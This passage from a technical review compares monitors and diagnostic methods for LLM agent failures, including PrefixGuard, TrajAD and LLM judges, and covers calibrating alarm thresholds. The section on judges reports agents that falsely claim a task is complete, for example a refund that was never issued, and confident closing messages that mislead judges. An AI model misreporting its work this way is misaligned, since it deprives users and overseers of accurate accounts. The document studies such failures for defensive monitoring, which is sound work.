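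AgentTether also repaired 65% of the 86 banking failures of an agent built on GPT-5.4, compared with 17% for plain retries. On Qwen3.7-max, it used about 13% fewer tokens per task than plain retries because the agent took fewer steps. But AgentTether requires a way to recognise failed runs, which τ-bench provides but most deployments lack.

### Two scores: successes and known failures

Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, use two anomaly scores instead of one. Their robot, a Boston Dynamics Spot, reads gauges in offices and industrial sites. They trained one model on videos of successful readings and another on videos of known failures, such as a gauge partly hidden by a pipe. Each model predicts the next camera image, and a large error means the video looks unlike that model's training data. Each score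 has its own threshold, so there are four possible combinations of high and low scores.

| | Fits the failure model | Does not fit the failure model |
|---|---|---|
| **Fits the success model** | No decision yet | Success |
| **Does not fit the success model** | Known failure | Unknown anomaly |

Unlike a model of successes alone, this shows whether the robot's problem resembles one that engineers have already seen. The robot can move its camera in response to a known failure and ask for help with an unknown one. Ho and colleagues report that the system separates the three outcomes with over 90% accuracy and decides earlier than a human observer. Their test set had 135 videos of about ten seconds each, and the unknown anomalies were shadows, glare and blur.

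The diagnosis is coarse because one failure model covers gauges that are hidden, outside the picture or viewed from too wide an angle. An operator who needed to distinguish these would have to train a model for each. The timing can also cause errors. As Ho and colleagues write the rule, the system decides as soon as either score crosses its threshold, so an unfamiliar problem that crosses the success model's threshold first would count as a known failure, even if it would have crossed the other threshold a moment later.

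An agent operator could build the same arrangement with one model of healthy runs and another of runs with a known fault, such as database timeouts. A run that fitted neither model would go to a person. But the system would still count a silent failure as a success if it fitted the healthy model.

### A sequence of events: PrefixGuard

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in passing symbols from a detector to a diagnostic stage. Its September 2026 version predicts failure with a neural network and uses the same symbols to build a small state machine that a person can inspect.

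PrefixGuard first turns each step into a record with seven fields: metadata, observation, action, tool, arguments, result and status. For each benchmark, a language model uses twelve sample steps to work out where each field is in the logs, and no language model runs after that. PrefixGuard represents each record as 4,096 weighted word and phrase counts, and a small network assigns it to one of 16 event types, or 32 for the largest benchmark. The network learns these types by grouping records in whatever way helps it predict failure, so two different tools can share a type.

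A recurrent network (a GRU) reads the events and updates a risk score after every step. Unlike a one-class detector, it learns from failed runs as well as successful ones. It needs only each run's outcome, from which Huang and colleagues compute a label for every step:

pₜ = 1 if the run fails and T − t ≤ H, and 0 otherwise

Here T is the length of the run and H is the warning horizon. If a run fails at step 20 and H is 3, steps 17 to 20 are labelled 1 and all others 0, even if the decisive mistake came at step 5. A short horizon therefore trains the network to recognise that a run is about to end badly, which is a different task from finding the mistake. With an unlimited horizon, every step of a failed run is labelled 1.

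Huang and colleagues tested the network on runs from four benchmarks: WebArena (web browsing), τ²-Bench (customer service), SkillsBench (varied tasks with written instructions for the agent) and TerminalBench (command-line work). They set each threshold so that 10% of successful runs would trigger a false alarm. In the next table, the lead is the share of a failed run that remained after the first alarm, averaged over all failed runs, with missed failures counted as zero. The last two columns show the state machine's results with its own threshold.

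| Benchmark | Horizon | Recall | Lead | False alarms | Recall, state machine | False alarms, state machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 3 steps | 51% | 4% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| WebArena | Unlimited | 66% | 40% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| τ²-Bench | 3 steps | 99.7% | 17% | 12% | 99.6% | 9% |
| τ²-Bench | Unlimited | 88% | 55% | 11% | 84% | 7% |
| SkillsBench | 3 steps | 74% | 6% | 9% | 39% | 4% |
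| SkillsBench | Unlimited | 70% | 56% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| TerminalBench | 3 steps | 96% | 22% | 10% | 96% | 6% |
| TerminalBench | Unlimited | 88% | 62% | 11% | 57% | 5% |

On τ²-Bench, the actual false-alarm rate exceeded the 10% target at every horizon, ranging from 10.8% to 13.1%. A longer horizon gives an operator much more time to act but often catches fewer failures.

The early warnings may partly reflect how hard each task is. Every task in the test set also appears in the training set, and TerminalBench has only 89 tasks for more than 34,000 runs. A network could learn that agents usually fail a certain task and raise an alarm at the start, before the agent has done anything wrong. Huang and colleagues state that they have not measured performance on unseen tasks or agents, which operators would need to know if their agents' work changes.

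A simpler detector, based on principal component analysis and trained only on successful runs, caught every failed run on three of the four benchmarks, with false alarms on 7% to 10% of successful ones. But its alarms came late, with a lead of only 4% to 8%, so recall alone makes it look better than it is. Failed runs in these collections may end in a recognisable way, which would explain both the high recall and the late alarms.

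Huang and colleagues measure how well a monitor ranks steps by risk using the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to the share of positive steps for a random one. Averaged over horizons, PrefixGuard scored 12 to 22 points higher than the best baseline on each benchmark. It also did much better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was prompted to estimate whether a run would fail within three steps. That comparison puts the language model at a disadvantage, because it had no examples from which to learn how long runs usually last.

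A GRU that received the word counts directly, without events, scored 0.4 to 2.4 points higher, so the advantage does not come from the event types. Using events lowers accuracy slightly but makes the state machine possible.

### From events to a state machine

The state machine is a deterministic finite automaton. It starts in a fixed state, and each event moves it to exactly one next state:

sₜ = δ(sₜ₋₁, zₜ)

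where zₜ is the event at step t and δ is a table of transitions. Every state has a risk, estimated from the runs that pass through it.

To build the automaton, PrefixGuard arranges all the event sequences from training in a tree, in which sequences with the same beginning share a branch. It then merges points in the tree whose risks are similar. Two points u and v, with observed risks r and numbers of visits n, can merge if

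|rᵤ − rᵥ| ≤ 1.36 (1/√nᵤ + 1/√nᵥ)

and if the same holds for whatever follows them. Suppose one history leads to failure 20% of the time and another 40%. With 100 visits each, the allowed difference is 27 percentage points, so they can merge. With 10,000 visits each, it is under 3 points, and PrefixGuard keeps them apart. The resulting automata have between 5 and 32 states on average, depending on the benchmark and horizon.

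An operator can replay a run as a path through these states and compare it with other runs of the same task. In one τ²-Bench task, an agent had to restore a customer's picture messaging. A failed run and a successful one began with the same diagnosis and purchase of extra data. The successful run then changed the phone's network mode from 2G to 4G/5G and stayed in a low-risk state. The failed run called an unavailable tool and repeated repairs that did not help. At step 13 it entered a state with a risk of 0.965, and the alarm went off. It returned to that state at step 19 and handed the customer over at step 20 with the problem unsolved.

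The path shows where the runs diverged, but only the log shows that the network mode was the reason. Huang and colleagues examined this limit by having AI agents review 500 failed runs for five patterns, such as repeated unsuccessful repairs. In 117 of the 428 instances they found, the path did not distinguish the relevant conditions. Most of these involved partial progress, in which the reviewed agent fixed one problem and left another.

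The automaton keeps 91% of the network's AUPRC on average, but only 72% on TerminalBench with a three-step horizon. On WebArena, it never raised an alarm. Huang and colleagues had 136 successful WebArena runs for setting the threshold, and at most 12 of them could score above it to stay within the 10% target. The network gives almost every run a different maximum score, so its threshold can be set precisely. The automaton has few states, and between 15 and 62 of the successful runs passed through the riskiest one. A threshold low enough for that state to raise an alarm would flag too many successful runs, so the threshold ends up above every state's score.

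On SkillsBench, a stricter merging rule reduced the number of silent automata from 13 of 24 to one, but increased the number of states from 9–14 to at least 80. An operator can avoid this trade-off by using the network for alarms and the automaton only for explanations. The two will sometimes disagree, as in one 96-step run where the network raised an alarm at step 3 and the automaton never raised one.

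### Checking five rules

Huang and colleagues also check the automaton against explicit rules. They attach the recorded tool calls to its transitions and combine it with a small checker for each rule, which stores facts such as an order's last confirmed status. They then use model checking, in which a program explores every reachable combination of states and reports those that break a rule. Because the automaton merges histories, it can join the start of one run to the end of another and produce a violation that no agent committed. Huang and colleagues therefore confirm each reported violation in the original log.

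They applied five rules to 359 retail runs from τ²-Bench, of which the benchmark scored 265 as successful.

| Rule | Violations among 265 successes | Violations among 94 failures |
|---|---|---|
| The order's status must permit the operation | 12 | 11 |
| Replacement lists must match in length, and a modification must change the item | 3 | 4 |
| The quantity must not exceed the number in the order | 0 | 1 |
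| A replacement must be an available variant of the same product | 1 | 1 |
| A refund must go to the original payment method or the customer's gift card | 6 | 3 |
| Any of the five | 21 | 19 |

The 21 violations are 8% of the runs that passed the benchmark's own test. In five of the 21, the shop's software never refused the forbidden request, so it doesn't enforce the whole policy. The rules came from reading the 94 failures in the same set of runs, so the counts don't show how many failures the rules would catch in new data.

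A violation also may not be the reason for a failure. In one task, a customer wanted to return a hose and a backpack and exchange a pair of boots, and preferred the exchange if only one was possible. One agent requested the return first, which changed the order's status, so the software refused the exchange. Another agent made the exchange first, and the software refused the return. Both agents broke the rule about order status, but only the first failed, because the customer didn't get the preferred exchange. An operator can use the rule to identify the blocked request, but needs the task description to see why it mattered.

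Separate rule checkers can find these violations from the tool calls without the learned automaton, and they gave the same results for every rule and every run. Combining the rules with the automaton improves the estimate of risk. In one test, a rule required the agent to read something between any two changes. Runs in one state of the automaton had a 14% risk of failing within three steps, but the rule split them into groups with risks of 10%, 16% and 31%. On τ²-Bench, this raised the automaton's AUPRC from 0.457 to 0.510. Similar rules on TerminalBench raised it by less than 0.02.

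That test used the learned event types in place of the actual tool calls. Event types that predict failure well can still give an operator a false explanation. For example, the type that Huang and colleagues labelled "change" included both rebooting a phone and checking whether it could send a picture message. A run that rebooted the phone and later made this check therefore broke the rule, even though the check changed nothing.

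### Typed facts: the ontology-grounded world model

Symbols can also have meanings defined in advance. *Ontology-Grounded World Models for Failure Diagnosis and Closed-Loop Repair* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) uses an ontology to do this for simulated robots. An ontology here is a fixed vocabulary of object types and the possible relations between them. For example, a task might require the fact in_region(plate, stove_front), meaning the plate is in the area in front of the stove.

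A world model, which predicts what will happen after a series of actions, can supply the facts that should hold at the end. The system can also read them from the simulator. Fixed rules then compare them with the required facts and create a record for each one that is missing:

missing = {f : the task requires f, and the current state does not satisfy f}

Each record contains the relation, the objects, the size of any shortfall, and a label for a suitable kind of correction. After a correction, the simulator's own success test determines whether the result is accepted. A message such as "The plate is not in front of the stove" is more useful than a high anomaly score, and anyone can check it, but it doesn't explain why the plate is elsewhere.

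The experiments provide little evidence about the value of the diagnosis. On LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten manipulation tasks, replaying recorded actions failed in 261 of 2,000 short segments, and the complete system corrected 142 of those failures. But one fixed learned component proposed every correction, whatever the diagnosis, and the system applied it by moving objects directly in the simulator, without a robot having to carry it out. In a maze task, the new system and its predecessor both succeeded in 94% of 50 trials. Wang and colleagues state that they did not measure the ontology's own contribution.

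The same design would suit the order-change shop because the required facts are easy to write down. The order must contain three lamps, and its total must be three times the current price. For an agent that writes research reports, someone would first have to decide which facts make a report correct.

### One model for both jobs

Every interface between a detector and a diagnostic stage discards some information. PrefixGuard reduces each step to one of a few event types, and AgentTether removes most of the log before its language model reads it. A single model that reads the whole run avoids this loss, because it can use the content of a tool result to decide both whether the run went wrong and where. The operator also has only one component to train and update.

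*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a version of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to label the record of a run "normal" or "anomaly" and, for an anomaly, to give the number of the first wrong step. The model can also check an agent at regular intervals during a run. When it finds an error, the agent goes back to the point before the wrong step and tries again from there instead of repeating the whole task.

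The main obstacle is usually the shortage of labelled errors, which Liu and colleagues avoid by making their own. They take a successful run, change one step and have a language model write a plausible continuation. Because they choose the step, they know where the error is without anyone having to look for it. This produced 31,742 faulty runs, each paired with its original, across tasks from mathematics to web browsing. Human reviewers agreed with the error's location in 94.5% of the 500 samples they checked.

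The errors include some that the other designs would mostly miss. A run counts as anomalous if it succeeds but takes needless steps, or if the agent keeps working after the task is complete or has become impossible. Liu and colleagues report that general-purpose language models do poorly at both detecting and locating errors in this data, and that TrajAD does better.

AgentForesight applies a similar approach to teams of agents. According to Huang and colleagues, it uses reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to find the decisive error while a run is in progress.

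A single model makes the most sense when an operator's failures resemble the ones in its training data. TrajAD's test runs come from the same procedure as its training runs, so its results can't show how it would handle failures that weren't injected. ReCast, which also learns from labelled steps, was much less accurate when its training and test data came from different collections. Injected errors may also contain traces of the language model that wrote them, and a detector could learn to recognise those traces instead of the errors.

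### Cost, evidence and missed failures

PrefixGuard probably needs the least compute of these designs to run on agents at scale, since it calls no language model after setup. Training takes between two minutes and about two hours. TrajAD must reread the history at each check, so its compute grows with both the length of the run and the number of checks. AgentTether's language model reads only failed runs, but each repair attempt reruns the agent, which takes far more compute than the diagnosis.

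A person can check a typed fact or a violated rule against the log in a minute or two. TrajAD gives the number of the step to look at but no reason for flagging it, and two people could disagree about whether that step is wrong. AgentTether's language model gives a reason, and its detectors point to the supporting evidence. The explanation is still the model's judgment, and it can be convincing but wrong.

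The designs differ most in how they handle new kinds of failure. Ho and colleagues' system has an explicit category for them. AgentTether needs no labelled failures, so a new kind of error can still stand out as unusual. PrefixGuard and TrajAD learned from past or invented failures and may classify a new one as healthy. The ontology can't record that a fact is missing unless someone declared it as required. For an agent whose tools and tasks change often, these differences may matter more than a few points of accuracy.

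If the detector misses a failure, the diagnostic stage usually never runs. Suppose a detector catches 74% of failures, as PrefixGuard did on SkillsBench with a short horizon, and the diagnostic stage finds the right step in 55% of those it receives, which is about AgentRx's average. If the two rates are independent, about 41% of all failures end with a correct diagnosis. The real figure could be higher, because failures with obvious signs are easier for both stages. A single model that does both jobs has a similar problem, because it gives no failure location for a run it classifies as normal.

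An independent check of the outcome limits the damage when a detector misses something. AgentTether starts from such a check, so its detectors can overlook a suspicious step but not a whole failed run. Wang and colleagues' procedure also handles cases where every required fact appears to hold but the run fails the simulator's test. It records these as unresolved disagreements, so the operator knows that either the list of facts or the way the system reads them is wrong.

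AgentRx and AgentTether assume that the run failed, so if a detector raises a false alarm and sends them a healthy run, they will probably report a cause of failure anyway. A diagnostic stage that checks the run against a set of rules can instead report that the run broke none of them. The operator then has either a false alarm or a failure that the rules don't cover, and should look at the run before changing the agent.

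## Checking an alarm and checking a diagnosis

When a monitor flags a run and a diagnostic stage assigns a cause, the operator has three claims to check, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | How to check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The run's score is unusual | Compare it with the scores of healthy runs that played no part in fitting the model | Whether the run failed |
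| The run failed | Compare the final state of the environment with the state the task required | Why it failed |
| The proposed cause is right | Correct it and run the task again, or test something it predicts | Whether other causes would also explain the failure |

### Is the score unusual?

Split-conformal calibration is an exact way of setting a threshold from held-out healthy runs, and it comes with a guarantee about false alarms. With n held-out scores and a target false-alarm rate α, the operator sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score in position

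k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 200 runs and a 5% target, k is 191, so nine of the 200 calibration runs score above the threshold.

The guarantee follows from counting. If a new healthy run comes from the same process as the calibration runs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. It sets off an alarm only if it lands in the top ten, and the probability of that is 10/201, or just under 5%. The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new runs would not change their joint probability. It doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve or the model to be good. Even a monitor that scored runs at random would meet the guarantee, because the guarantee limits only false alarms, not missed failures.

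A very small calibration set cannot guarantee a low false-alarm rate. A new healthy run has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring above all n calibration runs, so an operator needs at least 19 calibration runs to guarantee a 5% rate. Dubey requires at least 15 healthy runs, and with 15 the lowest rate this method can guarantee is 6.25%.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the operator might have collected. Any particular set gives a threshold somewhat too high or too low. With 200 calibration runs and continuous scores, the actual false-alarm rate will usually lie between about 2% and 8%. With 20 runs it could be as high as 17%, although the average is still just under 5%.

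Repeated testing also breaks the guarantee. If the shop runs ten independent monitors on every order, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, about 40% of healthy runs will set off at least one. The operator could lower each target to 0.5%, which requires at least 199 calibration runs, or combine the ten scores into one and calibrate that. A similar problem arises when the operator tries many thresholds or models on the same calibration runs and keeps the one with the fewest alarms. Its low alarm count is partly luck, which a fresh set of healthy runs would reveal.

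Deployed runs also arrive in a sequence, and neighbouring ones often resemble each other. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that this dependence violates simple exchangeability assumptions. If the shop's database is slow for an afternoon, hundreds of healthy runs may cross the threshold together. The average false-alarm rate over a year could still be near 5%, but an operator with enough reviewers for an ordinary day would have far too few that afternoon.

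Changing the deployment harms calibration the most, because the old healthy runs no longer describe the new ones. This happened when Dubey moved a monitor from one language model to another. The way calibration runs are selected can cause the same mismatch even if the agent stays the same. For example, if the shop counts an order as healthy only after the customer confirms it, and customers with complicated orders rarely reply, the calibration runs will be simpler than the runs the monitor checks.

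An operator can look for these problems by scoring a new random sample of healthy runs. If 30 of 200 set off alarms, the false alarm rate is 15%, far higher than an unlucky calibration set would explain. When failures are rare, most alarms come from healthy runs, so the overall alarm rate is a warning sign that takes less work to check. A sudden rise means that either more runs are failing or healthy runs have changed, and the operator has to inspect some runs to find out which.

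### Has the run failed?

Even a calibrated alarm is weak evidence of failure when few runs fail. Suppose 2% of an agent's 10,000 runs fail, and the detector has 60% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags 120 of the 200 failures and 490 of the 9,800 healthy runs, so its precision is 120/610, or about 20%.

Odds make it easier to see what a second check adds. Before the alarm, the odds of failure are 2 to 98. An alarm is 12 times as likely on a failed run as on a healthy one (60% against 5%), so it raises the odds to 24 to 98. A second check multiplies the odds again by its own ratio, provided its errors are independent of the detector's.

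The usual second check is an LLM judge. Dubey first assumed a judge that confirms 90% of failures and mistakes 2% of healthy runs for failures, a ratio of 45. Dubey then measured a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 labelled prompts. It confirmed 54.8% of failures and mistook 5.2% of healthy cases for failures, a ratio of about 10.5. The table applies both sets of rates to the 10,000 runs.

| Method | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
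|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 120 | 490 | 20% | 60% |
| Detector, then the assumed judge | 108 | 10 | 92% | 54% |
| Detector, then the measured judge | 66 | 25 | 72% | 33% |
| Measured judge on every run | 110 | 510 | 18% | 55% |

The measured judge makes the remaining alarms much more reliable, but the shop now finds only a third of its failures. On its own, the judge would be no more precise than the detector and would have to read all 10,000 runs instead of 610.

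These figures are rough because 161 prompts are too few to estimate the judge's rates precisely. The 95% confidence intervals are 44% to 65% for failures and 2% to 13% for healthy cases. Precision is 45% at the worst end of both intervals and 89% at the best. The assumed rates of 90% and 2% both lie outside these intervals.

Dubey also tested how the difference affects a policy that calls the judge only on selected steps. In simulated data, using the judge's assumed rates, the policy caught 82% as many failures as judging every step, with 8% of the calls. With the measured rates, it still saved most of the calls but caught 43% as many failures as judging every step.

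### When the judge and the detector disagree

The calculation treats the judge's errors as independent of the detector's, but they probably aren't. For example, both may wrongly flag an unusual but correct recovery. If the judge wrongly confirmed 20% of the detector's false alarms instead of 5.2%, precision would fall from 72% to 40%.

In Dubey's results, the judge's detection rate also depended on the type of failure. The judge caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of the cases in which the agent had received corrupted content. The monitor caught every case of corrupted content in the same collection of runs. If a team's agent mostly failed in this way, requiring this judge to confirm each alarm would therefore discard about four fifths of the correct ones.

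Such a shop would catch more failures by raising an alarm when either method flags a run. If the two methods err independently at the overall rates above, recall would rise to 82%, but precision would fall to 14%, and the judge would have to read every run that the detector did not flag. The choice depends on how bad a missed failure is compared with a wasted review, and on the agent, since Dubey's monitor was much worse at catching garbled or irrelevant tool results in other collections.

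### How well judges recognise failure

The largest direct test of judges among these studies concerns false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the environment shows otherwise. For example, an airline agent tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund, but the database contains no refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-bench. Of the 1,730 failures, 616 ended with a false claim of success, 753 ended with the agent admitting that it had not finished, and the rest were ambiguous.

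Advani labeled failures using the final state of the environment, then used word patterns in the closing message to separate false claims from honest admissions. A human reviewer agreed with this classification for 91.5% of a sample of 200 failures.

Five language models then judged whether the agent had completed its task in a smaller set of 295 runs. Advani tried five prompts, including one that listed criteria to check and one that included only the user's requests and the tool outputs, with everything the agent had written removed. In a further test, three of the judges also received the full task specification. The table shows how well each judge separated false successes from real ones.

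| Judge | AUROC, whole run | AUROC, best of the five prompts | AUROC, with task specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.538 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.573 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | not tested |

No configuration exceeded 0.65. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best when Advani removed the agent's closing message, which fits Advani's explanation that confident endings mislead judges. Comparing false successes with honest failures gives more direct evidence. Both are failures, so a judge that assessed only the outcome should rate them about equally, giving an AUROC near 0.5. The judges' AUROCs were between 0.18 and 0.30, so they usually rated the agent that admitted failure as worse.

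Advani also reports that judges score only 0.54 on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate apps for email, payments and shopping. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because all 200 AppWorld runs in that test were failures. Agents falsely claimed success in half of them and honestly reported failure in the other half. A perfect judge of task completion would label all 200 runs as failures and would also score about 0.5.

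A simple text classifier trained on labelled runs did better than the judges on τ²-bench, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. It weights words and pairs of words and takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge. But it needs labelled failures from the setting where it will be used. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, the AUROC was at most 0.70.

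Advani's headline comparison overstates the classifier's advantage. When each method flags 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the judge finds 13%. But the precision figures imply that only about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags only 10% of runs can find little more than a fifth of the false successes. The AUROCs, 0.83 for the classifier and 0.64 for the judge, are a fairer comparison because they do not depend on the share of false successes.

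Naagarajan and Streif tested an even weaker judge, Mistral-Small-24B. They asked it for the probability that each τ-bench run had failed and obtained an AUROC of 0.433 (95% confidence interval 0.358 to 0.501). On average, the model gave successful runs a slightly higher probability of failure (0.955) than failed ones (0.937). Naagarajan and Streif used only one model and one prompt for this score, and they state that it is not an upper limit on how well judges in general can perform.

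Some results are more favourable to judges. AgentForesight, the model trained to find errors while a run is in progress, has a published exact-match F1 of 66.4% on the AFTraj-2K collection. Dubey acknowledges that the telemetry monitor does not match this result. The two results use different measures, and AgentForesight's developers also released AFTraj-2K, so their model may be well suited to it. Even so, training a judge for the task seems to help a great deal. In Advani's study, giving a quarter of the weight to a judge and the rest to the classifier raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.855, so the judge detected some false successes that the classifier missed.

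All the general-purpose judges in these tests also date from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved since. How much newer models will help depends on why the judges fail. Naagarajan and Streif argue that the transcript doesn't contain the answer, because success depends on the database. A stronger model would not solve that problem. Advani argues that judges have enough information but fail to use it, because giving them the task specification did not improve their scores. If so, a stronger model could do much better with the same transcript. Either way, a judge that could query the database would have better evidence than one that reads only the transcript.

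### Checking the final state

The most direct way to tell whether a run failed is to check what it changed. For the order-change agent, a program can read the stored order after the run and check that it contains three lamps and totals €120. The result doesn't depend on how polite the agent's closing message is. τ-bench scores runs this way.

The operator often doesn't know the complete correct state, but a narrower check can still catch false successes. If the agent reports that it issued a refund, a program can look for a refund of that amount on that customer's account. This requires only the agent's report and access to the records. It would have caught the airline agent's missing $686, but it wouldn't catch an agent that issued the wrong refund and reported it accurately.

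Some evidence suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see the state. In Advani's data, false success accounts for 45% of failures on airline tasks and about 47% on retail tasks, where only the agent can change the environment. It accounts for 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check their own phone. Advani cautions that this comparison rests on one telecom domain with 15 false successes, and that the domains differ in other ways.

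A run can reach the correct final state and still be unacceptable. For example, an agent may change an order without the customer's consent but leave the database exactly as the customer wanted. PrefixGuard's rule checks found policy violations in 8% of retail runs that the benchmark had scored as successful. Cao and colleagues, cited by Advani, found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of reported successes on τ-bench. Their method relies partly on LLM judges, so it has some of the weaknesses described above, but it looks for violations that a check of the final state can miss.

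The check itself may be wrong. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, describe a system that writes new test tasks for agents, each with a program to check the result. They first confirmed that a reference solution passed each check and that doing nothing failed it. A separate language-model reviewer then looked for remaining faults. Over 1,451 rounds of building tasks, the first test rejected 349 candidates and the reviewer rejected another 638. The most common faults were these:

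| Fault in the test | Rounds |
|---|---|
| The agent could pass through a shortcut without doing the work | 565 |
| The program did not check the requested outcome | 323 |
| The program required something the instructions did not mention | 255 |
| The instructions left out a rule needed to solve the task | 220 |

The counts show that testing a check on one good solution and one empty one is not enough. The shop should also try plausible wrong results, such as an order with the right total but the wrong number of lamps. The counts do not show how often checks written by people are wrong, because a language model wrote these tests and one round could have several faults.

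A state check also needs a source of truth independent of the agent. If the agent's action and the program's expected result are both based on the same misreading of the customer's email, the wrong order will pass the check. Some results also have no simple correct state. For a research report, a program can confirm that the file exists and that its references are real, but a person or a judge still has to decide whether its argument is sound.

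### Replaying a run with one correction

A proposed cause can be wrong even when the run did fail. If the diagnosis names a step, the operator can test the diagnosis by restoring the state before that step, correcting the step and letting the agent continue. Success then supports the diagnosis only if the agent would usually have failed without the correction.

Language models vary from one run to the next, so a diagnosis tested by a single rerun could appear correct by luck. When Dubey rolled failed runs back to an earlier step and simply let the agent try again, 16% recovered. The operator needs repeated runs and a control in which the agent retries without the proposed fix.

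Suppose the diagnosis for the €150 order is that the agent misread a price of €40 as €50. Three versions of the replay test different things. The last column gives invented results for 20 attempts at each version.

| Version | What the operator does | What it measures | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the error | Leave the €50 reading in place and rerun the later steps | How often the agent recovers anyway | 1 of 20 |
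| Correct the error | Change the reading to €40 and rerun the later steps | Whether the correction rescues the run | 18 of 20 |
| Repeat the reading | Go back to just before the reading and rerun from there | How often the agent misreads this result | 17 of 20 |

The first two rows show that the misreading caused the failure. The third suggests that it was an occasional slip, so a rule that compares the price with the lookup result would be a better fix than rewriting the agent's instructions, which might achieve little. If only two attempts in the third row had succeeded, the operator would look for something in that lookup result that confuses the agent.

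Even when correcting one step clearly rescues a run, correcting a different step might have rescued it too. A run with two independent errors may still fail after the operator corrects one of them.

Naagarajan and Streif use a form of replay that doesn't run the agent again. They apply the task's correct changes to a fresh database and record the result. They then search the failed run for the first action after which those changes can no longer produce that result. The database always responds the same way, so one pass is enough, and the method needs no language model or graphics processor. It can show, for example, that the agent's third action made the goal unreachable, but not why the agent took that action. It also finds no such step when the agent failed by leaving out a necessary action, as it did in most of the failures they studied.

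Replaying with the agent takes more work. The three versions above require 60 partial runs to examine one failure. The operator also has to run the replays in a copy of the environment so that they don't send real refunds or emails. If a customer took part in the original run, someone has to simulate the customer's replies, because a corrected agent may ask different questions.

An operator who mainly wants to rescue the run may need fewer attempts. In Dubey's tests, rolling back and naming the failed check took an average of 6.4 model calls per recovered run, compared with 14.7 for retrying without a hint.

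### Testing what a cause predicts

An operator can also test a proposed cause before attempting a repair. *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes BeliefWeaver, a system that does this for agents working at a command line. When the agent gets stuck, a language model proposes several explanations. For each one, it specifies what may be wrong, where in the code to look, what evidence to collect and which test a repair should pass.

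BeliefWeaver then writes a diagnostic command for each explanation and runs it in a temporary copy of the environment, so the command cannot damage the agent's work. A language model compares the output with what the explanation predicted and returns a verdict of consistent, insufficient or contradicted. Only an explanation with a consistent verdict can guide the next repair. The system tests the repaired version, keeps it if the result improves and otherwise returns to the earlier state. It keeps the evidence after a rollback, so a failed repair can lower the priority of related explanations as well as the one it tested.

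The judge then only has to compare one prediction with one new observation, which is a much narrower task than deciding whether a whole run succeeded. But an observation that matches the prediction may also fit other explanations. If the shop's operator confirms that the lookup result contains €40, the reading component may have misread the price, or it may have read it correctly and a later component changed it. Checking the price that the reading component passed on would distinguish the two. As in consistency-based diagnosis, the most useful probe is one for which the explanations predict different results.

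Wu and colleagues tested BeliefWeaver on 113 tasks from three command-line benchmarks. It raised the overall score by 5.1 percentage points compared with letting the same agent continue as usual. BeliefWeaver also saves checkpoints, rolls back failed repairs and ranks the explanations, so the gain does not measure the value of the probes alone. The score measures how often the agent completed its tasks, which does not show that its diagnoses were correct, because an agent can sometimes repair a fault despite having the wrong explanation.

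The repeated calls to a large model are expensive. Wu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to handle four of the recurring tasks instead, including writing the probes and judging their results. This reduced the estimated cost of calls to the large model by 54.8%, and the system still scored 9.8 points above the reported baseline.

### Does the error recur?

Replay and probes examine the run that failed. An operator who plans to change the agent also needs to know whether it tends to make the same mistake on other tasks. ProbeAgent tests this by creating sibling tasks, which keep the condition thought to trigger the error but change the details around it.

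For each failure, a language model writes an explanation with four parts: the wrong or missing action, the point at which it occurred, the condition that triggered it, and the action that would have corrected it. In one example from the paper, an agent calculates a total from a spreadsheet but stops without saving the required report. A sibling task might ask the agent to query a database and save the answer in a different format. If the agent gets the answer but again stops without trying to save it, the same error has recurred. If it tries to save the file and the write fails, that is a different error, even though the file is missing in both cases.

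The system builds and checks the sibling tasks, runs the same agent on them and has a language model decide whether the original error occurred. It counts an error once per task, however many attempts reproduce it. If the error recurs in ρ of m sibling tasks, the result is as follows:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| m ≥ 3 and ρ/m ≥ 2/3 | A recurring behaviour of the agent |
| m ≥ 3 and 0 < ρ/m < 2/3 | Weak evidence of recurrence |
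| m ≥ 3 and ρ = 0 | Specific to the original task |
| m < 3 | Not verified |

Huang and colleagues collected 239 explanations in this part of their study, and 119 of them reached sibling testing within the budget. Of those, 25 had too few sibling tasks. Among the other 94, 48 (about half) did not recur, 26 recurred weakly and 20 (about a fifth) met the standard for a recurring behaviour. An operator who changed the agent after every plausible explanation would often be addressing a problem that seldom comes up.

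The categories are coarse with so few tests. Suppose an agent makes an error in 10% of attempts whenever the trigger is present, and the system runs three attempts at each of three sibling tasks. The system would find no recurrence 39% of the time and wrongly call the error specific to the original task. An error that occurs in 30% of attempts would meet the standard for a recurring behaviour about 73% of the time.

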